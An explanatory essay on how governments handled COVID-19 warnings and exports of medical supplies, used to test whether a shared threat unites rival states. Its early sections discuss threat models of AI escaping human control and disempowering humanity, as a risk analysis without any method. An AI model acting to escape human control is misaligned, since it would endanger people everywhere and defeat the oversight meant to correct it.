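# The international response to COVID-19 as a test of unity against a shared threat

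## What was being tested when COVID-19 spread?

COVID-19 reached nearly every country within a few months of early 2020, and governments and international bodies both competed and cooperated in response. Governments closed borders, blocked exports of masks and outbid each other for vaccines. They also shared scientific data and put money into a joint scheme to buy doses for poor countries. Scholars of international relations have studied this response to learn how states behave when the same danger hits them all. Some people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) now study it for a similar reason, since an AI system that escaped human control might also endanger every country at once.

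### The course of the pandemic

On 31 December 2019 the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, learned of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in the Chinese city of Wuhan. The cause was a new coronavirus, SARS-CoV-2. On 30 January 2020 the WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), then the highest level of alarm in international law. Countries outside China had by then reported fewer than 100 cases and no deaths, as he later recalled at a press conference (WHO, 2023). Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March 2020, and many people remember this as the WHO's declaration of a pandemic, but the WHO does not formally declare pandemics. The PHEIC was the formal alarm under international rules.

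The worst year was 2021, even though the first vaccines were already in use, because more lethal variants such as Delta spread and hospitals ran out of room. By the spring of 2023, deaths and intensive care admissions were falling and most people had some immunity. An expert committee advised Tedros to end the global emergency for these reasons, according to PAHO (2023), the WHO's regional office for the Americas. He did so on 5 May 2023, 1,221 days after the first report from Wuhan, although the disease had still killed someone every three minutes in the week before.

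The official count at that point, reported in UN News' *WHO chief declares end to COVID-19 as a global health emergency* (2023), was 765,222,932 cases and 6,921,614 deaths. These numbers are much too low. The WHO's *Global excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* explains that reported counts miss people who died without a test, so statisticians prefer to estimate excess deaths, which are deaths from all causes above the number expected from earlier trends. That measure also includes people who died of something else because the hospital was full. The WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) puts excess deaths at 22.1 million for 2020 to 2023, roughly three for each reported COVID-19 death. In 2021 alone there were 10.4 million, so 17.9% more people died that year than expected.

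Older texts often give 14.9 million excess deaths, an earlier WHO estimate that covers only 2020 and 2021. PAHO's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) reports it with a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million. All these totals are estimates. About half of all countries have poor mortality data or none, according to the WHO's *Global health gains face threat of reversal* (2026), so much of any world total must come from modelling.

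### The organisation, the rules and the powers

Governments founded the WHO by treaty in 1948 and still govern and fund it. Its main legal instrument in an outbreak is the International Health Regulations (IHR), binding rules that require states to detect, report and respond to health emergencies that may cross borders. The version in force when COVID-19 appeared dates from 2005, after the SARS outbreak and the spread of HIV had exposed weaknesses in the older rules. It leaves governments a good deal of discretion, for example to impose stricter travel and trade restrictions than the WHO recommends.

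China and the United States mattered most. China had the first known outbreak and so the first information. The United States had the largest economy and some of the most important vaccine makers, and it had been fighting a trade war with China since 2018. The European Union and the United Kingdom were the other big, rich buyers of vaccines, while India and Russia made their own and sent some abroad, partly to increase their influence there. The test was whether these powers would put aside old quarrels even though their survival did not depend on it in the way it would for two armies facing a third.

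### Two claims about a common danger

One answer is the "unity claim" that a shared danger makes rivals unite. In remarks of 4 December 1985, published by the Reagan Foundation (1985), Ronald Reagan said he had told the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, whom he had recently met, how easy their task would be if a threat suddenly came from a species on another planet. The two countries would forget their "little local differences". Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, has applied a version of the claim to AI. The site AiNews, in *Geoffrey Hinton*, reports that he told a seminar in Sweden that nations now racing for military AI may collaborate once AI threatens the existence of humanity.

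The opposite answer, the division claim, is that states compete even when they face a shared threat. Each government looks after its own people first, although joint action would leave all of them better off. Jennifer Welsh, a political scientist at McGill University, reads the pandemic much this way. Her paper *International Cooperation Failures in the Face of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022) describes governments that turned inward, competed for medical supplies and raced one another to secure vaccines, while rivalry between the United States and China made everything harder. Tedros said something similar on the day he ended the emergency, when he argued that the world had the tools but too little coordination, equity and solidarity to use them well. He was not a neutral judge, since his own organisation was under criticism and he was urging governments to sign a new pandemic treaty. Welsh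 had no such stake, and she also records real successes, such as regulators in several countries pooling their data on vaccines. The division claim therefore has to be that states stop cooperating when they would have to give something up, not that they never cooperate.

The claim about unity also needs to be more precise. "Common danger" can mean that the danger is in fact shared, or that the leaders concerned believe it is. An alien invasion like the one Reagan imagined would leave them in no doubt, but a virus might. Welsh points out that governments do not all see themselves as equally vulnerable to a pandemic, and not all of them consider it their most important health problem.

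In the AI debate, the two claims come up in an argument about animals, which Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) sets out briefly. Tigers and gorillas are stronger than people, yet their survival now depends on people, who are more intelligent. If people build systems much more intelligent than themselves, they could lose control over their future, as those animals did.

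A common reply is that people are not gorillas. No gorilla ever saw humans coming, warned the other gorillas and proposed a joint plan. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, supplies much of the material for this reply, though he takes limited comfort from it. Humans plan, communicate and cooperate in ways that other species cannot, he writes, and he finds the comparison with chimpanzees suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, whereas humans can shape many features of the AI systems they build. On whether people would notice a failure and correct it in time, his view is that they might well, with no guarantee. (He put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%.)

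The reply relies on people's ability to cooperate, which is real. But a fast-moving AI threat, meaning harm from an AI system outside its operators' control that spreads across borders within hours to months, would require whoever was in power to use that ability at short notice. As Carlsmith remarks in a footnote, the most powerful human actors are groups, such as countries and companies, rather than individuals. Even if people can cooperate, their states may not. The personal essay *People will try to make ASI* (artificial superintelligence) makes this objection to the hope that humanity will rise to the challenge, and lists the handling of pandemics among the precedents, along with climate change and the near-misses of the nuclear age. COVID-19 is attractive as evidence because it is recent, it affected everyone, and much of what governments did is documented.

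### When uniting pays, and when it doesn't

Both claims can be true of the same states at different times, and a little game theory helps explain why. In *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, Park and Tegmark (2023) model a conflict between two sides, each of which may consist of several parts. They had in mind workers whom AI might replace and the companies building it, but they also apply the model to the powers that fought Napoleon. Each side divides its strength equally among its parts. The parts fight one battle after another along a line of territories, and the odds in each battle depend on the relative strength of the two parts fighting. The war ends when one side has lost all its territory.

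Against a strong enough opponent, unity is the best policy. If a single undivided opponent has twice the defenders' total strength, Park and Tegmark's formula gives the defenders about a 33% chance of winning if they stand together, about 24% if they split into two parts, and only 10% if they split into five.

Why would they ever stay apart, then? Because joining has a price. Suppose that each member must pay a cost c at once to unite, and that victory brings it a benefit b in every later period, which it discounts at a rate r (the higher the rate, the less it cares about the future). Write q₁ for the chance of winning together and q₀ for the chance of winning apart. Joining is worth it for a member only when

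(q₁ − q₀) × b / (eʳ − 1) > c.

A government that thinks no further than the next election has a high r and stays out. A government also stays out if it believes the cause will be lost or won whatever it does, because q₁ is then hardly larger than q₀. The coalition forms only if all its prospective members agree, so one refusal can prevent it from forming. The alien invasion Reagan imagined would make the left-hand side enormous. A virus that kills a small share of those it infects makes the left-hand side much smaller, and its size varies by country.

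The model fits a pandemic badly in one respect. Its members win or lose together, whereas in a pandemic one country can come out fairly well while its neighbour does not. How far that is possible depends on what kind of economic good a defence is.

Some defences are public goods, which means that once they exist, nobody can be excluded from them and one person's use leaves no less for others. The usual example is a lighthouse, which guides every passing ship, including those whose owners paid nothing towards it. A published warning about a new disease works in much the same way.

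Public goods often create a collective action problem, in which each party does better by not contributing, even though all would gain if everyone contributed. Welsh gives the example of clean air. Every state benefits from it but would rather the others paid for it, and if they all reason this way, the air stays dirty.

An excludable protection is a defence that its owner can keep for itself. A vaccine dose is a clear example because only one person can receive it, and its owner decides who.

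Much commentary on COVID-19 treated it as a collective action problem over a public good, with free riders to blame. Welsh doubts this and compares the pandemic with climate change. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted, so a rich country cannot protect its own climate while others go on emitting. In an epidemic, however, it can protect its own people, at least in part, by buying vaccine and controlling its borders. Welsh calls the slogan "no one is safe until everyone is safe" a powerful moral imperative, but adds that not all governments accepted it as a statement of fact. Poor countries complained that a warning is of little use to a health ministry that has no tests, drugs or vaccines with which to act on it, so even warnings helped some countries more than others.

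### What passing would have looked like

Judging the two claims requires applying the same standard to every episode. Welsh lists the core functions of pandemic governance as surveillance and information sharing, the production and fair provision of treatments and vaccines, and stewardship of the system. Adding the trade in medical supplies and the search for the virus's origin, both of which governments openly quarrelled over, gives five measures.

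1. Prompt warning. A government that finds a dangerous outbreak tells the others within days what it knows, above all whether the disease passes from person to person, even though the news may bring travel and trade bans down on its own country.
2. Open supply. Masks, ventilators, drugs and the ingredients of vaccines keep crossing borders. If a government does limit exports, it does so briefly and lets its trading partners know.
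3. Sharing of defences by need. While vaccine is scarce, nurses and old people everywhere get it before healthy young adults anywhere.
4. Joint investigation. Scientists from several countries, rivals included, see the early patient records, the samples and the relevant laboratory files, and publish what they find.
5. Rules that hold under strain. Governments keep to the IHR and to their trade commitments when that is inconvenient, and they argue about the institutions from inside them.

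No government should be expected to meet these measures perfectly. One that vaccinated its own hospital staff and pensioners first, then sent doses abroad before vaccinating its twenty-year-olds, would have come close enough on the third measure to support the unity claim. The reason a government fell short also matters. If a ministry failed to report cases because it had no laboratories to detect them, that failure is not evidence of rivalry.

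The best tests of the unity claim are cases in which cooperation required sacrifice and the danger was no longer in doubt. Scientists would exchange data that both sides want whether or not the unity claim is right. A government that failed to act in early February 2020, when the outbreak was still overwhelmingly in China, may have misjudged the threat. That excuse was hard to defend by 2021, so vaccine allocation that year is a harder test of the claim than anything governments did in the first weeks.

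## Did states warn one another in time?

The WHO learned of the outbreak in Wuhan within about a day of the first urgent notices to the city's hospitals. Other governments waited almost three weeks longer to learn that the disease spread from person to person, which was the fact they most needed. Once they knew, most of them did very little until March. China's delay in sharing what it knew and the slow response of nearly every other government had rather different causes.

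### What the rules require

Article 6 of the WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) obliges a government to notify the WHO of any event on its territory that may amount to a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). Local doctors report unusual illness upwards, and the national authorities assess whether the event must be notified. They consider whether its impact on public health is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, or if the disease is SARS, smallpox, polio or a new subtype of influenza, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. It must then keep sending case numbers, laboratory results and whatever it learns about how the disease spreads.

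The 24 hours run from the moment the government finishes its assessment, not from the first sick patient. Under an annex, countries should be able to assess urgent events within 48 hours, but Article 6 sets no time limit for the assessment, so a ministry can delay the start of the 24 hours by continuing to ask for more tests. In Britain the health ministry must also sign off the notification, according to the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*. Governments including Russia, India and the United States later proposed writing the 48 hours into Article 6, according to a WHO compilation of amendments. The text in a 2024 Council of the European Union document still counts the 24 hours from assessment.

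If a government says nothing, the WHO can use other sources, such as press reports or a tip from another country. Before acting on them, it must ask the government to confirm, and the government has 24 hours to reply and share the information it has. The WHO must also offer to help assess the danger. If the government declines, the WHO may share its information with other states if the risk is large enough to justify it. When a government does report an outbreak, the WHO generally may not share that report with other states until it declares a PHEIC or confirms that the disease has crossed a border, with exceptions for outbreaks that look impossible to contain. The IHR contain no penalty for silence, and the WHO cannot send investigators into a country that refuses them.

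### From the hospital notices to the lockdown

The fullest record of what happened is the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), which is based on the panel's Authoritative Chronology. Tedros set up the panel at the request of the WHO's member states. It was led by Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia. Its members said they did not intend to assign blame, and one of them, Zhong Nanshan, had been a leading figure in China's response, so any bias in the record is probably towards leniency.

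On 24 December 2019, doctors in Wuhan sent a sample from a pneumonia patient to a private laboratory because the usual treatments were not working. According to the Chinese government's account, summarised in *The impact of Public Health Emergency (PHE) on the news dissemination strength*, a hospital reported several unexplained cases to the district disease control centre on 27 December. On 30 December, the city's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices. It also barred them from releasing information to the public, according to PBS's *A Timeline of China's Response in the First Days of COVID-19*. A Chinese business site still reported on one of the notices the next morning.

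According to the Independent Panel, the WHO then learned of the outbreak by three routes on the same day. Health officials in Taiwan saw the press reports and emailed the WHO to ask for more information. A machine translation appeared on ProMED, a website that circulates news of outbreaks, and the WHO's monitoring system picked it up. The WHO's office in China also noticed a public bulletin in which the Wuhan commission described 27 cases. None of these was a notification from the Chinese government. An AFP report in Dawn noted that the WHO later corrected its published account to make clear that its China office had raised the alert.

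The WHO asked Beijing for information on 1 January and again on 2 January. On 3 January it invoked the formal verification procedure, and Chinese officials briefed it that day on 44 cases. On 5 January the WHO alerted every government.

This may have breached Article 6. Lawrence Gostin, a specialist in global health law at Georgetown University, told BBC News (2021) that the outbreak was reportable and that the failure to report it "clearly was a violation". China could answer that it was still assessing the outbreak, so the time limit for reporting had not begun. The article's wording allows that defence, but I don't think it is strong, because one laboratory had already told a Wuhan hospital, mistakenly, that the virus was SARS, which states must always report.

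Chinese scientists sequenced the virus quickly, but the sequence did not become public until 11 January. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost the whole genome by 2 January, and a team in Shanghai submitted a complete sequence to GenBank, an open database, on 5 January. Laboratories abroad needed the sequence to build tests, and the WHO published its first test protocol on 13 January, two days after the release.

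The Chinese authorities were slower still to disclose how the disease spread. China's disease control agency activated an emergency response on 6 January without announcing it, according to a timeline from Oxford University Press (2024). An outbreak notice from before the first case abroad repeated the government's statement that there was "no clear evidence" of easy spread between people, and reported that 763 close contacts had produced no further infections (published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2025). The Lowy Institute's *Timeline of China's COVID-19 Response* records that in a closed conference call on 14 January, national health officials warned of a major public health event. That day, the WHO was still telling the public that it had no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission.

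By then Thailand had confirmed a case, in a woman who had arrived from Wuhan on 8 January. On 20 January, Chinese experts confirmed on national television that the virus was spreading between people, including to health workers. The Independent Panel thinks there were already signs of this by the end of December. Later studies could link only 55–66% of the early confirmed cases to the Huanan Seafood Market, so many patients had probably caught the virus elsewhere. The government locked down Wuhan on 23 January. The panel's companion volume, *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), points out that there had been few limits on movement until then, and people had been travelling widely within China and abroad.

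The Chinese government tells this story differently. *Fighting Covid-19* (2020), a white paper by China's State Council Information Office, calls the period from 27 December to 19 January a "Swift Response". The government also says that it always published information in a "timely, open and transparent fashion", as quoted in CNN's *The Wuhan files*. Some of this is fair. Wuhan published its bulletin one day after the hospital notices, the genome was published within a fortnight, and a joint mission of Chinese and WHO experts judged in February that the lockdown had worked. But "open and transparent" is hard to reconcile with an emergency response that nobody announced, or with the police reprimand on 3 January of Li Wenliang, a Wuhan doctor who had warned his colleagues. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*, written for American legislators, describes other attempts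 to discipline people who shared information.

Much of this secrecy kept information from the Chinese public, and there is little evidence that officials wanted to harm a rival. The secrecy is therefore weak evidence of competition between states, although it still harmed other states.

### The alarm and the lost month

The WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare a PHEIC after a committee of outside experts gives its advice. The committee met on 22 and 23 January and split over whether to recommend a declaration. In its *Second report on progress* (2021), the Independent Panel said it was unclear why the experts had not met sooner or why they could not agree. The Panel later concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. The committee met again a week later and recommended a declaration, which the Director-General made on 30 January.

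The panel also criticises the WHO's caution before that date. The WHO had mentioned that human-to-human transmission was possible and had told health workers how to protect themselves, but it based its advice on the balance of evidence. The panel argues that, with a new respiratory disease, the WHO could have told governments to assume such transmission until it was shown not to occur. That approach would produce some false alarms, and governments that have experienced several may ignore the next warning.

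After 30 January, though, governments could not easily plead ignorance. The committee had said that countries could still interrupt the spread if they found cases early, isolated them and traced their contacts. On 4 February Tedros told member states that China had 20,471 confirmed cases and 425 deaths, compared with 176 cases in 24 other countries. Governments still had time to act, but only a minority mounted a comprehensive response, and many waited until their own hospitals were filling up. On 11 March, when the WHO first described the outbreak as a pandemic, it reported 118,000 cases in 114 countries and said it was deeply concerned by both the spread and the "alarming levels of inaction".

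The Independent Panel calls February 2020 "a lost month". It says governments delayed because they did not grasp how serious the threat was or what to do about it, and because waiting seemed less disruptive than closing things down while they were unsure. Limited testing made this worse. Most countries at first tested only people who had symptoms and had recently been in Wuhan, so they found few infections in anyone else and could believe there were none.

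By 1 January, long before the PHEIC was declared, Taiwan and Hong Kong had announced that they would screen arriving travellers. South Korea, Singapore, Thailand, Vietnam and New Zealand later contained the virus aggressively, and the panel found that countries which recognised the danger early did much better. It had chosen the 28 countries in its review partly for their good or bad results, which may have exaggerated the contrast. Still, early action was clearly possible with the information that everyone had.

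The response of most governments in February 2020 fits poorly with both the claim that a common danger unites states and the claim that states respond to one selfishly. They did not unite, but most also failed to buy tests and trace contacts early that month, which even a government that cared only about its own citizens had every reason to do. It is more likely that their leaders did not yet believe in the danger.

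### Why a government might keep quiet

A warning about an outbreak mainly benefits other countries, while the country that gives it may lose trade and tourists within days. South Korea's 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, involved only 185 cases but cost US$2.6 billion in lost tourism revenue, according to the Independent Panel. Under the IHR, other states should avoid unnecessary restrictions, to limit the economic harm to countries that report outbreaks. This rule had little effect in 2020. By 23 March, 174 countries, territories and areas had travel restrictions. *Canada's response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic* cites this count and notes that scholars disagree about whether indiscriminate closures broke the rules.

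A health minister who learns of a dozen strange pneumonia cases has a reason to delay warning other states. Most such clusters come to nothing, and then the country loses nothing by staying silent. If the outbreak grows, the news will get out anyway, but other states will impose restrictions a few weeks later than they would have after an early warning. Waiting is therefore most tempting in the early days, when a warning would do the most good. A state may also report late because it lacked the capacity to detect the outbreak, as *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* notes.

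South Africa's experience with the Omicron variant is the clearest example of a country facing travel bans after honestly reporting a threat. On 24 November 2021 it reported a heavily mutated variant to the WHO, 15 days after the earliest confirmed specimen was collected. The WHO named it Omicron on 26 November. Britain suspended flights from six southern African countries that day, and from 29 November the United States barred most foreign travellers coming from eight countries in the region. By 28 November, the WHO had counted 56 countries with travel measures against the variant. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for being good at genetic sequencing.

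The bans came too late to keep Omicron out. *Genomic assessment of invasion dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1* (Tsui and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 115,000 viral genomes and found over 6,000 separate introductions into England. Six of the eight largest English lineages were already spreading when southern African scientists first reported the variant, and infections kept arriving from well-connected countries that the restrictions did not cover. *Dispersal patterns and influence of air travel during the global expansion of SARS-CoV-2 variants of concern* (Tegally and colleagues, 2023) estimated that South Africa accounted for no more than about 2% of Omicron's international spread, though the bans themselves may have lowered that figure. A ban might also allow a few more days for booster vaccinations without stopping a variant. But the bans harmed the country that had given the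 warning, while much of the virus travelled by other routes.

South Africa reported the Omicron variant even though countries had cut off flights after it reported the Beta variant a year earlier. So states sometimes report despite the incentive to stay silent. It probably helped that independent scientists did the sequencing and that laboratories in Botswana and Hong Kong had found the same variant, which would have made it very hard to hide.

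Reporting was much faster for COVID-19 than for SARS. The first SARS cases appeared in Guangdong province in November 2002, and China did not report the outbreak to the WHO until February 2003. It had no legal duty to report it, because the rules of the time covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. In December 2019, a few days passed between the first hospital reports of COVID-19 and the public bulletin.

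Yet SARS ended after 8,096 cases and 774 deaths, despite a delay of three months, mainly because people did not pass it on until several days after they fell ill. Screening and isolation could therefore catch them in time. People with COVID-19 could infect others before they had any symptoms, and perhaps 17–20% of those infected never developed any, so even a three-week delay in 2020 was too long.

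## Why did governments block exports of medical supplies?

In March 2020 most governments stopped doubting the danger, and many blocked exports of masks, protective clothing and drugs. Their hospitals were short of these goods, but each ban left less for other countries and gave their governments a reason to impose bans too. Export restrictions spread across the world within weeks, and some of the first affected close allies.

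### How many governments, and how fast

*Export Prohibitions and Restrictions* (2020), a note by the World Trade Organization (WTO) secretariat, reports that 80 countries and customs territories had restricted exports because of the pandemic by 23 April 2020. They most often restricted masks and face shields, followed by protective garments, then sanitisers and disinfectants. Some governments also restricted medicines, ventilators or food, and at least one restricted toilet paper.

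That total counts each of the 27 members of the European Union (EU) separately, although a single EU regulation covered them all. If the EU counts as one, the total falls to 54. It also includes governments that restricted food, some of which may not have restricted medical goods. The secretariat had to rely partly on news reports and government websites, because only 13 WTO members (counting the EU as one) had notified it of their restrictions.

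By 21 March, Global Trade Alert, a project that monitors trade policy, had already found 54 governments with curbs on medical supplies, according to *What the EU should do and not do on trade*, from the Brussels think tank Bruegel. This matches the adjusted WTO figure only by coincidence, since the two counts have different dates and cover different goods. *Trade policy responses to the COVID-19 pandemic crisis* (Evenett, Fiorini and colleagues, 2022) used the project's data to count the medical measures in force in the middle of each month.

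| 2020 | Export restrictions on medical goods | Measures to ease imports of medical goods |
|---|---|---|
| February | 6 | 13 |
| March | 49 | 24 |
| April | 120 | 141 |
| May | 126 | 170 |
| July | 109 | 172 |
| September | 114 | 183 |
| October | 107 | 149 |

These numbers are higher than the WTO's because they count measures, and one government might have several, such as a ban on masks, a licence for ventilators and a quota on another product. The researchers also accepted measures reported by the press or law firms, whereas later in the year the WTO listed only those that the government concerned had confirmed. By 9 October the WTO had 243 confirmed trade measures of all kinds, compared with 645 on food and medical goods in the researchers' dataset. The WTO's count is the better guide to how many governments blocked exports. The monthly series is more useful for seeing how fast restrictions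 increased, as it shows their number rising twentyfold in two months.

### The masks in Lyon

Italy had the first large outbreak in Europe and began requiring licences for exports of protective equipment on 26 February, according to Global Trade Alert. On 3 March President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would requisition all masks in the country, and the next day Germany banned exports of masks, gloves and protective clothing. The German ban also applied to sales to other EU members, as the law firm Allen & Overy explained in *Germany lifts Covid-19 prompted export ban for personal protective equipment*. That was a serious step in a union built around the free movement of goods. Germany's interior minister said the ban would ensure that local health workers had enough. The health minister, Jens Spahn, asked his European colleagues to remember that Germany, France and Italy had bigger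 and older outbreaks than their countries did, Medical Xpress (2020) reported.

The Swedish company Mölnlycke supplied masks to much of western and southern Europe from a warehouse in Lyon. France seized its entire stock there, an estimated six million masks, according to The Irish Times' *Coronavirus*. Customers had already contracted for all of them. A million each were for Italy and Spain, which needed them urgently, and most of the rest were for Belgium, the Netherlands, Portugal and Switzerland. The company ordered replacements from Asia, and France confiscated some of those as well. Sweden's prime minister raised the matter with Macron, and France eventually let two million masks go to Italy and Spain.

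On 15 March, the European Commission, the EU's executive, required a licence for exports of protective equipment to countries outside the EU. The trade economist Chad Bown explains in *How COVID-19 Medical Supply Shortages Led to Extraordinary Trade and Industrial Policy* (2022) that the Commission wanted to persuade member states to resume shipments to one another. It had also threatened Germany with legal proceedings, according to the law firm Steptoe. Germany lifted its ban on 19 March and France withdrew its national measure on 23 March, according to another law firm, Reed Smith (2020), although the dispute over Mölnlycke's masks lasted longer. The EU restored solidarity among its members partly by restricting exports to the rest of the world, and the licence requirement stayed in place until 25 May. Switzerland, Norway and a few other neighbours were exempted after five days, but exports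 to Africa and Latin America still needed a licence.

### The request to 3M

On 2 April President Donald Trump signed an order under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government put its own purchases ahead of other customers'. The order required 3M, an American maker of N95 respirators (close-fitting masks that filter out fine particles), to give priority to orders from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). It did not ban 3M's exports, though people often describe it that way. The administration separately asked 3M to stop sending US-made respirators to Canada and Latin America, which Global Trade Alert's *United States of America* classes as a request that the government could not legally enforce.

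3M publicly refused. In a statement of 3 April, 3M (2020) said that it was a critical supplier to health workers in those countries and that other governments would probably retaliate, leaving the United States with fewer respirators. The objection was practical as well as moral, since 3M had just obtained China's approval to ship 10 million respirators from its Chinese factories to the United States. The country as a whole also relied on imports. In 2019 it exported about $1.1 billion worth of medical equipment and imported more than $6 billion, according to the magazine Reason.

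The Trump administration and 3M settled their dispute on 6 April. 3M would import 166.5 million masks from China over three months and keep supplying Canada and Latin America (LaSusa 2020, *Trump Unveils Deal With 3M To End Mask Production 'Saga'*). But late the next day, FEMA issued a rule requiring its approval for exports of respirators, masks and gloves. The rule initially covered exports to Canada and Mexico, which FEMA exempted in a revision published on 17 April. Doug Ford, the premier of Ontario, claimed that American officials had held up three million of 3M's masks, according to an opinion column in the St. Louis Post-Dispatch.

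Bown finds little sign of lasting damage to this trade. American exports of masks and respirators to Canada and Mexico were 26% higher in the last three quarters of 2020 than a year earlier, though nobody knows how much higher they would have been without the controls. Even so, the Canadian and Ontario governments agreed in August 2020 to subsidise a 3M respirator plant in Canada.

### India's medicines

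India makes roughly a fifth of the world's generic drugs but depends on China for many of the active ingredients. When Chinese supplies faltered, India restricted exports of 26 pharmaceutical products on 3 March, including paracetamol and several antibiotics. Reed Smith's *India bans the export of 26 pharmaceutical products including paracetamol* (2020) describes the further restrictions that followed. On 25 March India banned exports of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Trump had promoted as a COVID-19 treatment, with exceptions for prepaid orders and humanitarian shipments. It removed the exceptions on 4 April. Within hours, according to widespread reports, Trump telephoned Prime Minister Narendra Modi to ask for supplies.

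India relented two days later. It lifted export restrictions on 24 of the 26 products and said it would send "appropriate quantities" of hydroxychloroquine and paracetamol to its neighbours and the worst-affected countries, but did not specify the amounts. Lokmat Times (2020) reported that finished paracetamol products became free to export on 17 April and the raw ingredient on 28 May.

Large trials later found that hydroxychloroquine did not help COVID-19 patients, but the dispute over it shows how a shortage could pass from country to country. Chinese factories slowed down, India protected its stocks, and the United States, which got almost a quarter of its imported drugs from India, put pressure on Modi. A small country without Trump's leverage would have had to hope that India considered it a neighbour or badly affected.

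### How one ban leads to the next

A simple calculation shows why export restrictions multiply. Suppose the world market has 100 units of masks. Suppose also that the price elasticity of demand is a constant −0.5, which means that a 1% rise in price reduces the quantity buyers want by only about 0.5%. Hospitals that badly need masks will pay a lot more before they buy many fewer. The price then varies with the quantity on the market to the power −2:

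new price / old price = (new quantity / old quantity)⁻²

One exporter now keeps 20 units of masks at home, and the price of the remaining 80 rises to 0.8⁻², or 1.56, times its original level. When a second exporter does the same, the price reaches 0.6⁻², or 2.78, times its original level. The second withdrawal is the same size as the first but adds more than twice as much to the price. A third would raise the price to 6.25 times its original level.

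By the time the third exporter considers a ban, foreign buyers are offering its manufacturers nearly three times the old price, so its own hospitals must match that or go without. It has also learned that it may not be able to buy abroad if it runs short. Its case for a ban is therefore stronger than the first exporter's was, even if it has no more patients than the first did. The WTO calls this a domino effect. It adds that governments may defeat their own purpose, because a ban that holds down the price at home also gives local firms less reason to make more masks and smugglers more reason to take them abroad.

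The calculation assumes that output does not respond to price, which is reasonable for a few weeks but wrong for a year. It also leaves out the surge in demand, and the result depends heavily on the elasticity, which is only an illustration. Evenett and colleagues made a similar estimate using elasticities that other economists had published in 2019, and concluded that export bans raised world prices by about 22% for masks and 20% for protective clothing. In their data, bans covered some 40% of world exports of protective equipment. With an elasticity of −0.5, losing that share would have nearly tripled the price, so they must have assumed that buyers were far more sensitive to price. I doubt that hospitals were so flexible in April 2020, when their wards were filling up. But the method also treats every ban, however short, as if it had stopped all the trade it covered. The true effect on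 prices could be well above or below their figures.

### What the trade rules allowed

Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the core WTO treaty on goods, forbids bans, quotas and other limits on exports, apart from taxes and duties. But it lets a government restrict exports temporarily "to prevent or relieve critical shortages" of food or other products essential to its country. In an earlier dispute over Chinese raw materials, the WTO's appeal judges read this to mean that the measure must be limited and bridge a passing need, and that the shortage must be of decisive importance, as the shortage of masks in March 2020 surely was.

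A government could also rely on Article XX(b), which permits measures necessary to protect human life or health. This is harder to use because the government has to prove that the measure is necessary, and a complaining country can propose a less restrictive alternative that would work equally well. The measure also must not discriminate arbitrarily between countries or be a disguised restriction on trade. Most members that notified the WTO cited one or both of these provisions.

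So most of the bans were probably lawful, at least at first. An open-ended ban is harder to describe as temporary, and about half of the medical and food measures in the global dataset had no end date in 2020. Members also had to notify the WTO of new restrictions "as soon as possible", and within six months at the latest. Germany lifted its ban after 15 days, so a government could have imposed and lifted a similar ban months before it had to report it. Like the duty to report outbreaks under the International Health Regulations, the deadline was too loose to help in the most critical weeks.

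Trade ministers of the G20, a group of large economies, promised on 30 March that emergency measures would be "targeted, proportionate, transparent, and temporary". More than three weeks later, the WTO still complained that buyers could not find out which countries had restricted which products.

### Did the bans make sense?

Governments had a serious defence for blocking exports, since a health minister's first duty is to the people whose taxes pay for the hospitals. Nobody knew in March 2020 how many masks the coming months would require, and deaths from a shortage would be worse than the mostly financial loss from a surplus. Supplies were also short. According to Bown, China's exports of masks and respirators were 12.5% lower by volume in the first quarter of 2020 than a year before, and its exports of protective garments were 22.1% lower. By early April, the American national stockpile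 of protective equipment was essentially empty.

This defence justifies holding back some of what a country makes. It does much less to justify France's seizure of masks that Italian and Spanish buyers had already ordered from a Swedish company, when Italy's need was greater than France's. A ban also cannot help with goods that a country does not produce. American factories made about 500 million nitrile gloves a year before the pandemic, but the country used 1.8 billion a week during it, according to the head of the government's supply task force, whom Bown quotes.

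Price data give the critics only limited support. In April 2020, Chinese export prices for masks and respirators were more than eight times their December level, and prices for shipments to the EU were more than thirteen times as high. But China denied restricting exports, and by April it was shipping almost double its usual volume, so most of the price rise must have come from surging demand. American export prices to Canada and Mexico slightly more than doubled at their peak, and European prices for masks and protective garments also rose much less than Chinese ones. Bown wonders whether the controls restrained prices for buyers who could still get supplies. He also notes that EU exports did not jump when the licensing scheme ended, which suggests that Europe's own demand had held them down. If so, the scheme did less harm abroad than its critics feared, though it also secured fewer extra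 masks for Europe than its supporters hoped.

Poor importing countries had the strongest complaint about export bans, but it is also the least documented. China, Germany and the United States supplied more than 40% of the world's exports of protective equipment, according to *Free Trade or Medical Supplies*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. A country with no mask factory could do little if they stopped selling. When Chinese prices rose to eight times their old level, a health ministry on a fixed budget could buy only an eighth as many masks. But the WTO's case that bans hurt such countries most rests on economic reasoning, not measurement, and Bown's trade figures are for China, the EU and the United States. Nurses in poor countries very likely went without masks because richer governments outbid theirs, but it is much less clear how many went without because of a ban.

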